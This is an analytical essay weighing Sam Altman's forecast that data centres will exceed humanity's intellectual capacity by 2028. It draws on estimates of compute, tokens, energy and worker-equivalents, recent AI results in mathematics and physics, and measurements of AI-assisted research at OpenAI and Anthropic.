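If the number of agents grows 2.6-fold in 2028, in line with the chip projection, the best models could run 86 to 445 million agents at once by the end of that year. At human speed, these agents would work as many hours as about 360 million to 1.9 billion full-time workers. About 3.6 billion people have jobs, so the agents would do less work in total than people do, even if they could do all the same tasks.

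Three things could close the gap. If agents worked three times as fast as people, the top of the range would rise to the equivalent of 5.6 billion workers, and agents would pass humanity if they could do about two thirds of its work. Capacity might also grow faster than the number of chips suggests. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents rose 4.6-fold while raw processing power rose 2.6-fold. At the faster rate, the top of the range at human speed would be 3.3 billion. Finally, the upper bound for cheap models would grow to the hours of about 22 billion workers, so these models would have to be able to do only a sixth of human work to match humanity.

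Nobody has measured the share of tasks well. Judging by Hong's tests on everyday work, it is clearly below one, and presumably lower for cheap models than for the best ones. The calculation also assumes that every chip runs agents and none trains new models, although in 2025 OpenAI used only about 44 per cent of its chips to run models.

Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, is more bullish. Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI和Anthropic拥有的AI劳动力，将超过全人类* reports that he expects OpenAI's AI workforce alone to grow from 10 million to a billion within three years and to exceed the world's population by the end of the decade. A hundredfold rise in three years is about 4.6-fold a year, which matches the growth that Li measured. Patel's forecast therefore requires OpenAI to keep pace with the existing trend for years, but it doesn't require a sudden acceleration.

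### Energy

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so the brains of 8.3 billion people use 166 gigawatts, or about 1,450 terawatt-hours a year. All the world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, and the International Energy Agency projects 1,000 by 2030. At a steady growth rate between those figures, data centres would use about 750 terawatt-hours in 2028, roughly half as much as human brains.

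Energy use is a poor measure of thinking, because a bad program can use as much electricity as a good one, but it does show how efficient machines would have to be. To hold most of the world's intellectual capacity on half the energy brains use, data centres would have to do about twice as much thinking per kilowatt-hour as brains do. The requirement is higher in practice, since data centres also stream films and store e-mail. If AI used 300 of the 750 terawatt-hours, machines would have to be about five times as efficient as brains.

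Whether chips or brains use energy more efficiently depends on how many operations per second a brain performs, which is uncertain. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that those chips need over 10 gigawatts, or about two thirds of a kilowatt each. A brain running on 20 watts is about 33 times as efficient as such a chip if it performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations per second, but only a third as efficient if it performs 10¹³.

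Comparing energy use per task avoids that guess. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI imply that one H100 equivalent performed about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, using about 16 kilowatt-hours. At that rate, GPT-5 would have used between 8 and 460 watt-hours on a software task that takes a person an hour. The person's brain uses 20 watt-hours in that time, so on tasks GPT-5 could do, it would have used from less than half to 23 times as much energy as a brain.

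That range has probably moved in the machines' favour since. The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI. Prices also reflect profit margins and the cost of chips, so energy per task has probably fallen more slowly, but even a fraction of that rate would make a fivefold advantage over the brain achievable by 2028. Tasks that models cannot do with any amount of electricity are the harder problem.

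The energy figures cast more doubt on the chip projection. At two thirds of a kilowatt each, 370 million H100 equivalents would use about 2,200 terawatt-hours a year. Newer chips are more efficient. OpenAI's power capacity tripled in 2025 while its processing power grew about fourfold, Epoch AI estimates, so processing per watt rose by about a third. Three more years of such gains would reduce the total to about 900 terawatt-hours, still more than the 750 implied by the International Energy Agency's projection for all data centres in 2028. Either the agency's projection is too low or growth in the number of chips will slow. If that growth slows, the projected totals for words and workers will be lower too.

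### Which measures favour Altman

The table assumes that the growth in chips continues. The token figures range from those for growth limited by capacity to those for growth at the recent tenfold rate. The worker figures assume human speed and do not account for the share of tasks that AI can do.

| Measure | People | Data centres, end of 2026 | Data centres, end of 2028 | Ahead by Altman's date? |
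|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processing, brain at 10¹⁵ | 8.4 billion H100 equivalents | 57 million | 370 million | No |
| Processing, brain at 10¹³ | 84 million H100 equivalents | 57 million | 370 million | Yes, at peak speed |
| Tokens written, against speech | 180 trillion a day | 100–200 trillion | 1.2–20 quadrillion | Yes |
| Tokens written, against thought | 2 quadrillion a day | 100–200 trillion | 1.2–20 quadrillion | Only with fast growth |
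| Workers, best models | 3.6 billion | 50–260 million | 0.4–1.9 billion | No, at human speed |
| Workers, cheap models | 3.6 billion | Up to 3 billion | Up to 22 billion | If they can do a sixth of the work |
| Energy | 1,450 terawatt-hours a year | 560 | 750 | No |

Altman's remark about ChatGPT's words suggests that he may have been thinking of something like tokens, and measured in tokens his date is reasonable. The estimate of workers running on the best models is closer to what most people would mean by intellectual capacity, because it is based on how much work the machines could do. By that measure, the end of 2028 looks early but not absurd. If the agents worked at human speed and could do every task, continued growth of 2.6 times a year would take the top of the range past the human workforce in 2029 and the bottom in 2031. The more tasks the agents cannot do, the later those dates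 would be.

### Adding unlike abilities

This arithmetic assumes that intellectual capacity can be added up. A critic might object that, like athletic ability, it isn't a single quantity. Models can translate more text in a day than all living human translators, but they still run shops badly, and translating more text wouldn't help them run shops better.

Suppose that data centres can do 1,000 translations and one difficult negotiation a day, and that people can do 100 of each. Counted by jobs, 83 per cent of the capacity is in data centres. If a translation is worth $1 and a negotiation $1,000, the data centres' work is worth $2,000 and the people's $100,100, so the data centres' share drops to 2 per cent. The share depends on how much weight each task is given, so Altman's claim that data centres will have "more" is neither true nor false until somebody chooses the weights.

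Economists face the same difficulty when they add up unlike things such as haircuts and ships, and they solve it by using prices. The $90 billion a year that 01.me counts as AI revenue is about 0.15 per cent of the roughly $60 trillion that the world's workers earn. But prices understate how much work machines do, because machines are cheap. Epoch AI puts GPT-5's cost for an hour-long debugging job at $1 to $10, against $50 to $100 for an engineer. If all AI revenue bought work at that discount, the same work would cost between $450 billion and $9 trillion at human wages, or at most 15 per cent of what workers earn. Even that estimate is generous, because it values all AI use, including casual chat, as skilled engineering.

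Counting every copy of an AI model at full value will also overstate capacity for research, though the total may be about right for routine work such as answering customers' e-mails. Fortune (2026) linked Altman's prediction to a warning from Anthropic that each AI cluster would have the brainpower of 50 million Nobel prize winners. But 50 million copies of one laureate, all working on one problem, would mostly have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. Epoch AI has argued that the progress of even millions of automated researchers could be limited by how well they can divide and recombine their work.

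I think these objections defeat the claim as a precise statement about a tipping point.

A rough total can still matter for work and for power. If data centres can run several hundred million agents that do some office jobs passably, wages in those jobs will depend on that number, whether or not the agents can also do harder work such as negotiating a merger. Li and Bye expect that agents will be able to work more hours than all knowledge workers in the United States do today.

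Who holds power depends more on who owns intellectual capacity than on how much of it there is. Human intellectual capacity is spread across 8.3 billion people, each of whom can resign, strike or refuse an order, whereas companies own the data centres. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI processing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI used 20 to 30 per cent of the world total in 2025, and Patel expects most AI labour to be concentrated in two laboratories.

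Nothing special happens when data centres reach 50 per cent of the world's intellectual capacity. The world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff. A company that ran 100 million capable agents would directly command almost fifty times as many workers, even if people still held nine tenths of that capacity.

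## The mathematics and physics results Altman cited

In his New Delhi speech, Altman supported his forecast by saying that AI had advanced in little over a year from school mathematics to research mathematics and new physics. According to Stellar Moments, he said at Express Adda the next day that AI had been fairly good at high-school mathematics a year before, was competing in the world's hardest mathematics contests by the summer of 2025, and had just solved seven of ten research problems that mathematicians had set as a test.

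The two accounts differ on how capable AI was at the start. It "struggled" in the speech but was "doing okay" in the interview, and the interview is probably closer to the truth. In the first half of 2025, the physicist Alex Lupsasca got stuck on an equation describing the magnetic fields around pulsars, a type of star. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) reports that a paid version of ChatGPT solved it in 11 minutes, using a formula from an obscure Norwegian journal of the 1950s, though it left a typo in the answer. Recalling an old formula is easier than inventing one, but it is hard to believe that a system able to apply this one had struggled with school algebra a few months earlier.

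### The 2025 Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which secondary-school students write proofs for six problems over two days. Each problem is worth seven points. In July 2025, an OpenAI model reached gold-medal level with 35 points out of 42, the equivalent of full marks on five problems. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it was a general-purpose reasoning model, not one built only for mathematics.

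Dozens of teenagers also won gold that year, so the result put AI level with the best school students. Olympiad problems differ from research because contestants know that each problem has a fairly short solution they can find in a few hours with school-level mathematics, whereas researchers often don't know whether the statement they are trying to prove is true.

### First Proof

The ten research problems Altman cited came from *First Proof*, a test that eleven mathematicians published in February 2026 (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026). The mathematicians chose questions that had come up in their own work and that they had already solved with proofs of about five pages or less. They had not posted the proofs anywhere, so a model could search the internet without finding them. They put encrypted solutions online and released the key on 13 February.

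Stellar Moments is therefore wrong to call the problems "unsolved". Most were lemmas, the intermediate steps in longer papers, and many were too minor to publish on their own, but they were still hard. The sixth question concerns networks of points joined by links. The matrix *L* records all the links, and *L*ₛ is a matrix of the same size that records only the links inside a chosen group of points *S*. The group is "ε-light" if the matrix ε*L* − *L*ₛ has no negative eigenvalues, which roughly means that links inside the group make up only a small part of the network's connections. The question is whether a constant *c* exists such that, for every ε between 0 and 1, every network of *n* points has an ε-light group of at least *c*ε*n* points.

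OpenAI attempted all ten problems with an internal model that was still in training, and posted the results on 14 February. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that six of its answers had "a high chance of being correct", Scientific American reported. By 20 February, the day of Altman's interview, OpenAI had lowered that count to at least five: its answers to problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10. It now considered its answer to problem 2 incorrect and said several others were under review.

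Altman's reported count of seven is higher than either figure. It would be right only if at least two of the other four attempts, at problems 1, 3, 7 and 8, were also correct. The organisers did not grade the first round, so there is no official score. Mathematicians discussed the submissions in an online forum and reached an informal consensus on which were correct.

OpenAI's researchers also helped the model. They suggested strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts, asked for clearer explanations after experts had commented, and for some problems chose the best of several answers. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) points out that the prompt for problem 6 told the model to try "a BSS barrier type argument". BSS stands for Batson, Spielman and Srivastava, and the last two helped set the First Proof problems. The hint made it much easier to find an approach.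 Anthropic is a rival with an interest in playing down the result, but OpenAI also admitted that its process fell short of a properly controlled evaluation.

A second round in June 2026 was much stricter. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four AI systems themselves on ten new problems, with a 24-hour limit and no human help once a run had started. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and university teams had built the other three on public models. About thirty experts then refereed the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them.

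For seven of the ten problems, at least one of the four systems produced a proof that was essentially flawless or needed only minor corrections. Because this total combines the four systems' results, it does not confirm Altman's figure, which was for a single system. For a problem about random processes, one system found a correct approach that differed from the human solution and impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry. Three systems solved another problem by adapting a proof from its author's earlier paper, and several solutions copied his terminology and labels without citing him. Referees complained that solutions covered routine steps in detail but glossed over the hardest ones.

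Altman's general claim that AI could do research-level mathematics was therefore sound, even though his number was doubtful. Four months after his speech, publicly available models could prove some results of the kind mathematicians need in their own papers. He had described how an internal model performed with human help, and the June test found comparable ability without that help.

### The gluon formula

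Altman's "novel results in theoretical physics" almost certainly referred to work on gluons that OpenAI had announced on 13 February. Gluons are the particles that carry the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Physicists calculate the probability of each outcome of a collision from a quantity called an amplitude. Each gluon has a helicity, plus or minus, depending on how it spins relative to its direction of travel. According to a standard argument, if one gluon has minus helicity and all the others have plus, the amplitude is zero at "tree level" (in calculations that leave out quantum loops), except when there are only three gluons.

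In *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) found a gap in the standard argument that these amplitudes are zero. The argument relies on a choice of reference direction that is impossible when the gluons' momenta line up in a particular way, known as half-collinear. In that case, the amplitude can be nonzero.

No particle collider could observe this directly, because the alignment requires either complex numbers for the momenta or Klein space, which has two dimensions of time and two of space. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) says that the interaction "can in fact arise under specific conditions", but does not mention Klein space. Physicists study such settings because a simple formula there can reveal structure in the theory that is hard to see in ordinary calculations. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein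 gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) confirms that the textbook conclusion holds outside this special case.

The physicists chose the problem, suspected that the amplitude was not zero, and worked out the first cases by hand. The expression has one term for three gluons, two for four, eight for five and 32 for six, and it soon becomes unmanageable. They could not find a simple version. They had tried ChatGPT in the spring of 2025, but "it just fumbled", Andrew Strominger of Harvard told the Harvard Gazette.

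GPT-5.2 Pro succeeded where the earlier version had failed. It simplified the expressions for one minus gluon decaying into several plus gluons, spotted a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of plus gluons. In this case, the part of the amplitude that matters is always 1, −1 or 0. An internal OpenAI model then worked for about 12 hours, arrived at the same formula and proved it. The physicists spent a week checking the result by hand, partly with a standard method that builds large amplitudes from smaller ones.

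So the physicists knew where to look, and the model found and proved the formula. Anthropic traces the idea that such amplitudes live in a special region to earlier work by Edward Witten and others, and calls the model's part pattern recognition. That seems slightly ungenerous, since a model also supplied the proof. Strominger said that his team might have found the trick the next day or never. Lupsasca called it the first significant discovery in theoretical physics "done by an AI", but he had joined OpenAI in October 2025, and he describes the physicists as contributing more than that phrase suggests.

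OpenAI said in February that the physicists had already used GPT-5.2 to extend the work to gravitons, the hypothetical particles that would carry gravity. *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) followed in March. Altman's plural "results" was therefore defensible, though the two were closely related and came from one project.

### From a few results to hundreds

Results came faster after the speech. Nature reported that in May an OpenAI chatbot solved a problem the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed 80 years earlier. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a $1 million reward as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede describe the heated dispute that followed over how much credit belonged to human mathematicians.

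On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The success rate was therefore about 9 per cent, counting partial progress. That is low, but most of the problems were open questions in mathematics, and knowing the number of attempts makes the result more informative than a famous success reported without it. Using a single prompt also addresses one criticism of First Proof, because it leaves little room for hints.

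OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 papers the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One day is not long enough to find most mistakes in hundreds of papers, so the small number of withdrawals is weak evidence that the rest are correct. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reported in November that about 45 per cent of the papers came with code that let a computer check the proof, leaving roughly 400 for people to check.

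Chandra and colleagues, in *TheoPhysEval* (2026), gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished physics research calculations, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. It got the right final answer on 49, at an average cost of under $3. Several of its answers had first looked wrong because the human solutions contained errors. In the gluon project, physicists had stated the problem and a model had done the calculation they could not finish. By October, a model could do well-defined calculations like these almost every time, though people still had to define the problems.

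### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous result came on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns prime numbers, which have no divisors except 1 and themselves, and it limits how irregularly they can be spread. If π(*x*) is the number of primes up to *x*, and li(*x*) is the standard estimate of that number, the hypothesis implies that for all but small values of *x*:

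|π(*x*) − li(*x*)| < √*x* · ln *x* / 8π

(The π on the right is the circle constant.) For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and under the formula the estimate can be off by at most about 1.1 million.

AI had proved a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a few weeks earlier. It limits the error to roughly *x* raised to some fixed power below 1, whereas the full hypothesis gives a power of about one half. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported in October that human experts had worked through the proof and that one mathematician called its implications "staggering".

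Alpöge's proof is much harder to read. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the proof took up more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge had not yet published a conventional paper.

Checking the proof took about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it after four tests. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, two separate tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement, and several independent programs checked the proof itself. Two of those programs have been formally proved never to accept a false result.

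Both Alpöge and Claude contributed ideas. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simplified setting, then guided Claude to the right version of the full problem. The proof is based on an argument for a simpler relative of the hypothesis. That argument uses the number of times a root repeats, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Claude suggested imitating the repetition with a chain of about √*X* theta lifts for a sum of length *X*. Theta lifts are operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge describes dozens of moments like this suggestion and says that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

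In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, argues that Claude could not have found the proof without months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. He may be right, but Claude did much more here than GPT-5.2 had done for the gluon physicists. They had asked GPT-5.2 to simplify an expression, whereas Claude supplied central ideas in the proof.

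Hardly anyone expected a proof so soon. In August, Howlett's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that Claude had made progress only on a related question. In July 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus still put the date of a proof in the 2040s, and just before the announcement they put it at 2035, according to Mowshowitz. Their forecasts may have been slightly out of date, but even the last one was off by nearly a decade. Altman's February speech now looks cautious about the speed of progress in mathematics.

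### Solving problems and doing research

Altman said that a superintelligence would do better research than the best scientists. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, argued that AI companies harm the subject by using famous problems as benchmarks. Their paper, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Terence Tao and colleagues, 2026), accepts that AI can solve major problems, but argues that a solved problem is only a proxy for the understanding that mathematicians want.

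The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, two months later, fits their argument well. Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, but a 250,000-page argument explains very little until somebody shortens it. De Toffoli and Duede go further and say that this is not a proof, because a proof must be intelligible to people and give them insight. Their definition seems too strict, since the statement is true whether or not anyone can follow the argument, and mathematicians can build on it. It is too early to assume that nobody will understand the proof, since experts did come to understand the quasi-Riemann result.

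The medallists' objection is mainly about what mathematics is for, and an AI could be superhuman at an activity they consider secondary. The objection affects Altman's forecast because research includes choosing which problems to solve. Abouzaid and colleagues write that the most important parts of research usually involve working out what the question is and developing ideas to answer it. Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, only after William Thurston found a new way to think about such shapes and Richard Hamilton invented a technique for changing them. In their second paper, the First Proof organisers say they have no concrete way to test whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or frameworks.

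In the main results described here, people chose the question. The ideas Claude supplied for the Riemann proof suggest that models can now help develop a framework, at least when a mathematician has set the goal. A system that outperformed every mathematician at proving given statements would meet part of Altman's research standard, but it might still be a poor judge of which statements were worth proving.

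### From mathematics to everything else

Whether AI can meet the rest of Altman's standard, including running a company, depends largely on why it improved so quickly at mathematics. If the main cause was better reasoning in general, AI should improve in other fields too, but if it was the ease of checking answers, progress may stay concentrated in fields where answers are easy to check.

Automatic checking helps both in training a model and in using it. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a checker grades them, and training makes successful approaches more likely. Abouzaid and colleagues note that the answers in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that OpenAI funded, are numbers or formulas, so a program can grade them and developers can use such problems for reinforcement learning. Lean can grade complete proofs for the same purpose. It also helps a trained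 model write proofs, because the model can discard a failed step and try again. At one mistake per 100,000 lines, a proof of 17 million lines would contain 170 mistakes, and any of them could invalidate the proof if nothing caught it.

Substituting human judgement takes much more time. First Proof's organisers gathered about thirty experts for two days to grade 39 solutions, which is up to one and a half days of an expert's time per solution. Training a model may require millions of graded attempts. A chief executive's decisions would be even harder to grade.

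Marcus uses this difference to argue against transfer to other fields. Alpöge and Claude relied on Lean and its library Mathlib, which contains more than two million lines of formal mathematics, and medicine and business have nothing similar. He compares the proof to the 1997 defeat of world chess champion Garry Kasparov by IBM's computer Deep Blue, which led to little outside chess.

The comparison is weak in one respect, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas the models that do mathematics also write software, answer medical questions and draft contracts. Some evidence also suggests that skill in one field transfers to another. According to the Harvard Gazette, OpenAI had concentrated on coding and had not taught ChatGPT to work on complex physics problems when Lupsasca found it could reproduce one of his best calculations in under half an hour. But physics calculations, like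 code, can be checked, so this is evidence only of transfer between checkable fields.

The evidence is less encouraging for work that is harder to check. In Epoch AI's tests of everyday work, the leading models fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee, even though they came from the same two companies that had just produced the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs. If mathematical ability carried over fully to office work, these models should have done much better.

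Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned for decades that advanced AI could cause human extinction, argues for broad effects without relying on such direct transfer. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, he says the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. He also points out that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign, so nobody can dismiss it as a famous problem that happened to suit AI, as they could with some earlier successes.

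He accepts most of what Marcus says about checking but draws the opposite conclusion about how much it matters. A company cannot quickly test whether a merger was wise, but it can test whether a new training method produces a model with higher scores. If AI becomes superhuman at that kind of research, it might find ways to learn work that nobody can easily check. The weak point is the word "definitely". A Lean proof is either valid or not, but a higher benchmark score may mean only that a model has become better at the benchmark. Each test of a training method can also use a great deal of computing power.

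## How AI that does AI research could speed up progress

Much like Yudkowsky, Altman expected faster progress because AI can help build better AI. The Decoder reported that at Express Adda he pointed to the systems OpenAI was already using internally. If AI does some of the research that improves AI, and better AI does that research faster, each improvement speeds up the next. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, or RSI. Without RSI, early superintelligence could still arrive by 2028 if existing trends are steep enough, but a fast takeoff would be unlikely.

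### What Altman thought in 2023

In February 2023, Altman wrote in an OpenAI essay, "Planning for AGI and Beyond", that AGI could come soon or late and that the takeoff after it could be slow or fast. Many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was an early AGI followed by a slow takeoff. A slow takeoff would give researchers time to solve safety problems by experiment, and give everyone else time to adapt. An early AGI would make a slow takeoff more likely, because the world would not yet have a large stock of chips that the new system could use to advance quickly.

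In the essay, written long before 2026, Altman allowed for a fast takeoff, saying that an AGI able to accelerate its own progress might bring major changes surprisingly quickly. By the time he spoke in India, he expected this faster course, which is the more dangerous one by the essay's own standard. His argument about chips has also weakened, because at the rate the world's stock of AI chips is growing, an AGI built in 2027 or 2028 would have a great deal of hardware to expand into.

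### The research loop

Much AI research consists of finding an improvement and getting it into the next large model. A researcher might think of a better way to choose training text, for example. Somebody writes the code, along with tests to measure whether a model has improved. The team then compares a small model trained with the change to one trained without it. If the change helps, the team tries it on larger models, because many changes that help a small model do nothing for a big one. Somebody watches each run for bugs and unsafe behaviour. The changes that pass these checks go into the main training run, which produces a new model that helps with the next round of research.

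OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report subtitled "The view inside OpenAI", describes a similar sequence and warns that a failure at any step can hold up the whole loop. OpenAI sorted its coding agents' work into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Between January and August 2026, the agents did more in every phase. At the start of the year they mostly wrote code, and by August they also did much more technical support and monitoring of training runs. Some teams held office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them.

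High-level planning remained a tiny part of what the agents wrote. According to the same report, people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

Chips are the other limit. An agent may write the code for an experiment in ten minutes instead of a day, but if the training run takes a week, the researcher still waits a week for the answer.

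### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026, two weeks before Altman's speech. OpenAI called it the company's first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". Its engineers had used early versions to debug the model's training, manage its deployment and diagnose its test results.

The statement was accurate but much narrower than it sounds, because all of that is support work. It saves engineers time, and catching a bug early can save weeks of training, but people had already decided what kind of model to build and how to train it.

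The models' role had grown by the autumn. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes interviews in which OpenAI's researchers credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said that Codex had helped generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra about pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would remain better than the models at coming up with ideas. Interviews are weak evidence, and the same researchers complained about "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgement. Still, a move from debugging to pretraining ideas in about nine months is what one would expect from Altman's argument.

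### The limit set by the remaining work

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes half of the work ten times as fast. Fifty days shrink to five, but the other fifty stay as they were. The project now takes 55 days, so the whole goes only 1.8 times faster. The general formula is Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about computers with many processors in 1967:

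*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the original work that AI speeds up, *s* is how many times faster that share becomes, and *S* is the speed-up of the whole.

| Share of work sped up (*p*) | Whole project, if *s* = 10 | Whole project, if that share takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times faster | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |
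| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

Automating the first half of the work at most doubles the speed, however good the AI is, while going from 95 to 99 per cent can raise the maximum speed-up fivefold. A laboratory could therefore automate more and more of its research for years with only modest gains, then speed up sharply as it automated the last human tasks. That pattern is consistent with Altman's faster takeoff, but it also means that a laboratory may have automated an impressive share of its research today without yet working much faster.

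OpenAI also says that the tasks that are hardest to automate will take a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks. In the 100-day project, the half of the work that isn't sped up takes 50 of the final 55 days.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* provides a figure for *p* in the formula. According to The Rundown AI, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of the work from a broad prompt, with a person supervising. The measure weights tasks by how long they take people, as *p* requires, but it relies partly on Claude's own ratings. If the work Claude led had taken no time, and AI had not helped with anything else, Anthropic's research would have gone about 1.35 times as fast as without AI.

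The formula assumes that people keep working in the same way, but they may not. When code takes almost no effort to write, a team can try twenty small variations instead of choosing two, and it may learn more from each run on the chips. The formula also leaves out the labour of checking the code, which reduces the gain. Der Spiegel (2026) reported that AI writes more than 80 per cent of the code for Anthropic's AI systems, but that developers have to check it line by line. One researcher told the magazine that "the real gap on the way to autonomous systems is verification".

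### OpenAI's November measurements

The most detailed public figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) of 18 November, subtitled "The jagged frontier". OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed the tasks that researchers gave them without anybody stepping in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

| Type of task | Earlier success | Later success |
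|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs | – | 79% (August to mid-October) |
| Writing code to run and serve models | – | 25% (August to mid-October) |

Serving code is the software that delivers a finished model's answers to users. It has to be fast and reliable for a huge number of people at once, which may be why working on it was so much harder for the agents than monitoring a training run for problems.

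Use of the agents also grew quickly. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. Researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 a day. Part of the increase may come from a switch to more expensive models.

OpenAI also counted how long the agents ran. In August the research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, and by October the average was 5.7 per researcher. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that 3.1 agent-workdays means 24.8 hours of running time, totalled across agents working in parallel. An agent that spends eight hours failing to fix a bug adds a full workday to the total, so the August figure doesn't mean that AI did three people's work.

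### Why task success is not research speed

The doubling from 23 to 46 per cent may overstate how much the agents improved, because researchers choose what to delegate. Suppose half of a team's delegated tasks are monitoring and half are serving code. At OpenAI's success rates, the agents would complete 52 per cent. If the team learned from experience and made monitoring three quarters of the total, the agents would complete about 66 per cent without having improved. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assigned. The doubling could also understate the improvement if people hand over harder jobs as their trust grows.

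A success also saves less time than the length of the task suggests. Imagine a task that would take a researcher three hours. Explaining it to an agent takes 15 minutes, checking the result takes 30, and if the agent fails, the researcher does the whole job alone. With a success rate of *q*, the researcher spends this many hours on average:

0.75 + (1 − *q*) × 3

At March's 23 per cent success rate, delegating a three-hour task takes an average of 3.06 hours, slightly longer than doing it without AI. At October's 46 per cent, it takes 2.37 hours, which makes the researcher about 1.3 times as fast. The task would take 1.38 hours at the 79 per cent success rate for monitoring, and three hours at the 25 per cent rate for serving code, so delegating it would save no time in the second case. The times for explaining and checking are invented. In practice, researchers usually rescue a struggling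 agent instead of starting again, which saves more time. OpenAI found that in the first half of 2026, people had to intervene at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that eventually succeeded.

Even if AI saves researchers a lot of time, they may not produce more research. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, compares three measures in OpenAI's November charts. Researchers' token use had risen about 900 per cent since July, and lines of code per contributor had risen enough to suggest an eightfold gain in productivity, but experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. OpenAI had reported in September that experiments per person reached a record in August, while noting that its supply of chips had also grown. If the chips are already fully used, more code cannot produce more experiments. The experiments may have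 improved, though, which a count would not show.

OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up to keep their AI agents. The median respondent would have traded 40 per cent of their team's headcount, or 30 per cent of its computing power, for three months of access. Taken literally, the headcount answer means that a team of six with agents is worth about as much as a team of ten without them, so the agents multiply the team's value by about 1.7. That is a substantial gain from tools that the median researcher had used only modestly at the start of the year, but it is far less than tenfold. The question was hypothetical, and even so, people may hesitate to trade away colleagues.

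### A model of self-improvement

Amdahl's law gives the speed-up at one moment. It leaves out the feedback in Altman's argument, in which faster research produces better AI and so makes the next round of research faster still. Economists who study innovation have a simple model that includes it:

d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *R*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

*A* is the quality of AI software, the left-hand side is how fast *A* improves, *R* is research effort and *c* is a constant. One way to measure *A* is by efficiency, so that it doubles when the same chips can train an equally good model in half the time.

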